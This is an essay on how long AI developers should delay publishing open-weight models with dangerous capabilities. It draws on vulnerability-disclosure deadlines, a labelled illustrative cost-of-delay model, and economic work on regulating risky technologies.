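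The evidence from Project Zero applies best to firms with large security teams, such as Microsoft and Apple, which receive most of its reports. Each report gives one maker an exact description of one flaw, whereas a town council that hears that a capable hacking model will be public in six months has to work out for itself what to repair. Volunteers who maintain open-source software are somewhere in between.

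Anthropic's reports from Project Glasswing also came with a 90-day deadline. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May but had repaired only 629 flaws by 2 November, so at least three in five of the early reports had gone more than five months without a repair. Some of those were duplicates or reports that maintainers had rejected, so the true failure rate is lower, but it is still far above 3 percent.

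### Why the date should not move

Google wrote in 2015 that deadlines seemed to work best "when enforced consistently". Project Zero made exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two related processor weaknesses that took 216 days.

If a developer says it will publish a model's weights "when defenders are ready", each unprepared organisation gives it a reason to wait, so organisations can get more time by putting off the work. Those that prepared early will have spent money sooner than they needed to, and will probably wait next time too. A fixed release date removes this incentive because organisations can't delay the release by staying unprepared.

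Anthropic has been less strict than Project Zero. In November 2026 it gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. This was reasonable because many of the maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, but it also showed them that the deadline can be extended.

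Some defenders will not be ready by a fixed date. By July 2025 Project Zero had published 95 flaws that had no repair. It argues that this does little harm, because one flaw is usually only part of a working attack and the repair tends to follow soon after. Neither reason applies to an AI model, because published weights are a complete tool and no later repair removes the capability from them. A developer that sets a date therefore needs a narrow exception that it announces in advance, such as a single extension of a few weeks if a particular repair is nearly finished.

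In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extensions and the extra 30 days it had given users to install a repair before it published the details. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a repair exists, and will shorten that deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Attackers with AI are now more likely to find the same flaw while it is still secret, so each extra day of secrecy protects users less. Delaying a model's release is likewise less useful when a rival is close to publishing an equivalent model.

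The software makers that Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden switch to a 30-day disclosure deadline would expose flaws they had not yet repaired and force them to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. Some might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero kept the 30-day limit but gave almost 14 months' notice.

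From January 2027, Anthropic will set shorter patch deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, though it will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". A deadline that people cannot meet does not make them faster, so the length of a delay has to partly reflect how long the work takes.

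### A simple model of the cost of waiting

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody has measured its inputs for a real release. It uses four quantities:

- *b* is the benefit that people lose for each month the weights stay private.
- *h* is the harm per month just after release if the developer publishes at once.
- τ (tau) is the time constant of adaptation, the number of months that defenders need to cut the monthly harm to about 37 percent of its starting level.
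- ρ (rho) is the speed of preparation before release as a fraction of the speed after it. If ρ is 1, people prepare just as fast before release. If it is 0, they do nothing until the model is out.

If the developer publishes at once, the harm *t* months later is *h*·e^(−*t*/τ) a month, which adds up to *h*τ over time. A delay of *d* months gives defenders the equivalent of ρ*d* months of progress, so the harm starts lower and its total falls to *h*τ·e^(−ρ*d*/τ). Adding the benefits lost during the delay gives

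total cost = *b*·*d* + *h*·τ·e^(−ρ*d*/τ).

Another month is worth waiting for as long as it prevents more harm than the *b* it costs. After *d* months, one more prevents about ρ*h*·e^(−ρ*d*/τ). Setting this equal to *b* gives the best delay:

best delay = (τ/ρ) × ln(ρ*h*/*b*).

If ρ*h* is no larger than *b*, even the first month of delay does at least as much harm as good, so the developer should publish immediately.

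Suppose that each month of delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, and that an immediate release would at first cause $200 million in harm a month, so that *h* = 2*b*.

| Speed before release (ρ) | Time constant (τ) | Best delay | Total cost with no delay | Total cost with the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.2 months | $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 1 | 36 months | 25 months | $7.20 billion | $6.10 billion |
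| 0.75 | 6 months | 3.2 months | $1.20 billion | $1.12 billion |
| 0.75 | 36 months | 19.5 months | $7.20 billion | $6.75 billion |
| 0.5 | 6 months | None | $1.20 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 0.5 | 36 months | None | $7.20 billion | $7.20 billion |

Slow adaptation justifies a much longer delay, even though each month of preparation cuts the monthly harm by a smaller percentage. With a time constant of 6 months, the first month of full-speed preparation cuts the monthly harm by 15 percent. With a time constant of 36 months, the cut is less than 3 percent. But when people prepare at full speed, each month of delay in effect lets society skip the worst remaining month of harm. If defences improve quickly, the next month would have been noticeably milder, so skipping it is worth less, and the loss from waiting soon exceeds the harm avoided. If they improve slowly, the tenth month would have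 been nearly as bad as the first, so it is still worth skipping.

If defenders prepare at half speed, a month of delay spares society only half a month of harm, which is worth at most $100 million, the same as the month costs. If they prepared at 40 percent of full speed, as software companies did before disclosure in the study by Arora and colleagues, harm would have to start above $250 million a month for any delay to be worth its cost.

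A firm date may therefore matter more than a longer delay. With a time constant of 6 months, a four-month delay in which defenders prepare at half speed has a total cost of $1.26 billion, more than publishing at once. If a credible date brought preparation up to full speed, the cost would fall to $1.02 billion. Waiting eight months at half speed would prepare defenders equally well but cost $1.42 billion.

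Evidence that people prepare slowly weakens the case for delaying a mildly dangerous model but supports a longer delay for a very dangerous one. If harm starts at $800 million a month, the best delay is 12.5 months when defenders prepare at full speed and 16.6 months when they prepare at half speed, because each month still saves more than it costs and slower defenders need more months.

### What the model leaves out

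A developer cannot achieve a 25-month delay if a rival will publish an equivalent model sooner. Suppose a rival is certain to do so after four months, roughly the current lag between open and closed models in hacking. If preparation runs at full speed with a time constant of 6 months, a four-month delay saves almost all of the possible $184 million. If the time constant is 36 months, it saves $357 million, about a third of the possible $1.1 billion. The lag is therefore long enough for defences that people can finish quickly, but far too short for the slow ones that would justify the longest delays.

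The calculation also treats harm as a steady flow to add up and compare with lost benefits. This works for fraud and most hacking but poorly for a deliberately caused pandemic, because one attack could do more damage than decades of fraud, and the people it kills cannot adapt afterwards. A supporter of delay can include such an attack in *h* as a large average figure, but the result then depends almost entirely on a guess about a very unlikely event.

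If defences never improve, τ is infinite and so is the best delay, provided that ρ*h* is larger than *b*. People who want lasting restriction hold this position. They disagree with supporters of delay mainly about whether anyone can build a defence, which for some dangers is a disagreement about the size of τ.

Developers also release new models every few months. If a stronger model came out every six months, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers would face five more models before it finished. The calculation leaves out the protection that the new computers would give against all of them. But if developers delayed every model, customers would have to wait longer for each one.

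The calculation also leaves out who bears the costs. A delay can benefit a hospital while hurting a small firm that wanted a cheaper model, and a $100 million gain for the hospital does not obviously cancel a $100 million loss for the firm.

### Waiting to learn whether the danger is real

In the calculation above, everyone knows that the model is dangerous, and the only reason to wait is to build defences. Developers often don't know whether a model is dangerous, so they can also wait to find out. OpenAI spent nine months watching for misuse of GPT-2 and found very little. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this second reason for waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

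In one model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back and suffer lasting damage. If a disaster is possible, it should come sooner or later, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that it never will. The best policy in this model is to let the safest sectors switch first and the others later.

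In their worked example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot go back. By their formula, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output can grow by 2.6 percent a year with the new technology, compared with 2 percent with the old one.

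If output grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth should slow adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that waiting a few years matters relatively little. But solving their equation for these numbers shows that the safest 7 percent or so of sectors should adopt the faster technology sooner, the first of them after about 9 years instead of 18. All the others should wait longer, the most dangerous about 59 years instead of 43.

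The result holds only where a disaster would do damage at least as large as the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman treat their numbers as an example, and the forty-year figure doesn't indicate when to release an open-weight model, since rivals would publish equivalents within months.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they admit that people might learn more from early use. Researchers have already learned a good deal from the fast spread of GLM-5.3 about what criminals can and cannot do with such a model. If most of the learning comes from use, a long delay mainly postpones it. Their model also leaves out defences, and so omits the main reason that Toner and others give for waiting.

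Their practical proposal is harder still to apply to open weights. They show that a government could improve on a free market by barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting other sectors decide when to adopt it. Companies would otherwise adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A government can restrict a hospital's use of AI this way, but once a model can be downloaded, hackers can use it as soon as farmers can. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to offer the model as a monitored service first and publish the weights later.

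Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system at once or must test it with limited access, then uses the test results to allow the release or withdraw the system. For open weights, the test has to come before publication.

### Putting dates on release

Z.ai came closest to an open release with a fixed delay when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for an announced two weeks. Defenders knew how long they had, but two weeks was too short for most of them to do much.

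In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed granting an antitrust safe harbour only to AI companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. American AI companies have asked Congress for the safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models, without breaking competition law. The institute argues that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so firms that want to build on downloadable models cannot plan around them and choose Chinese models instead.

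The aim is to get more American models released, but a schedule would also help defenders. A software company that knew when the next model was due could plan its repairs around the date. The evaluation makes the date less certain, since a model that failed would have to wait. But a hospital could not delay the release by postponing its own work, as it could if developers promised to wait until defenders were ready, because the result depends on the model. The evaluators would still have to say in advance what counts as passing. If they judged each model by how well society had prepared for it, the date would again depend on the slowest defenders.

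AI developers could also adopt two of Project Zero's rules. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving the details (Willis, 2025). An AI developer could likewise announce that a model can build working exploits, and when it will publish the weights, while keeping them private until then. Project Zero may also publish early if somebody else has already revealed the flaw. A developer with the same rule would release its model as soon as an equivalent was available.

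Companies could decline the Manhattan Institute's bargain, and it would not bind Chinese developers, which publish the strongest open-weight models. Defenders would know roughly when an American model would make a scheduled capability available to everyone, but a Chinese model could do so sooner.
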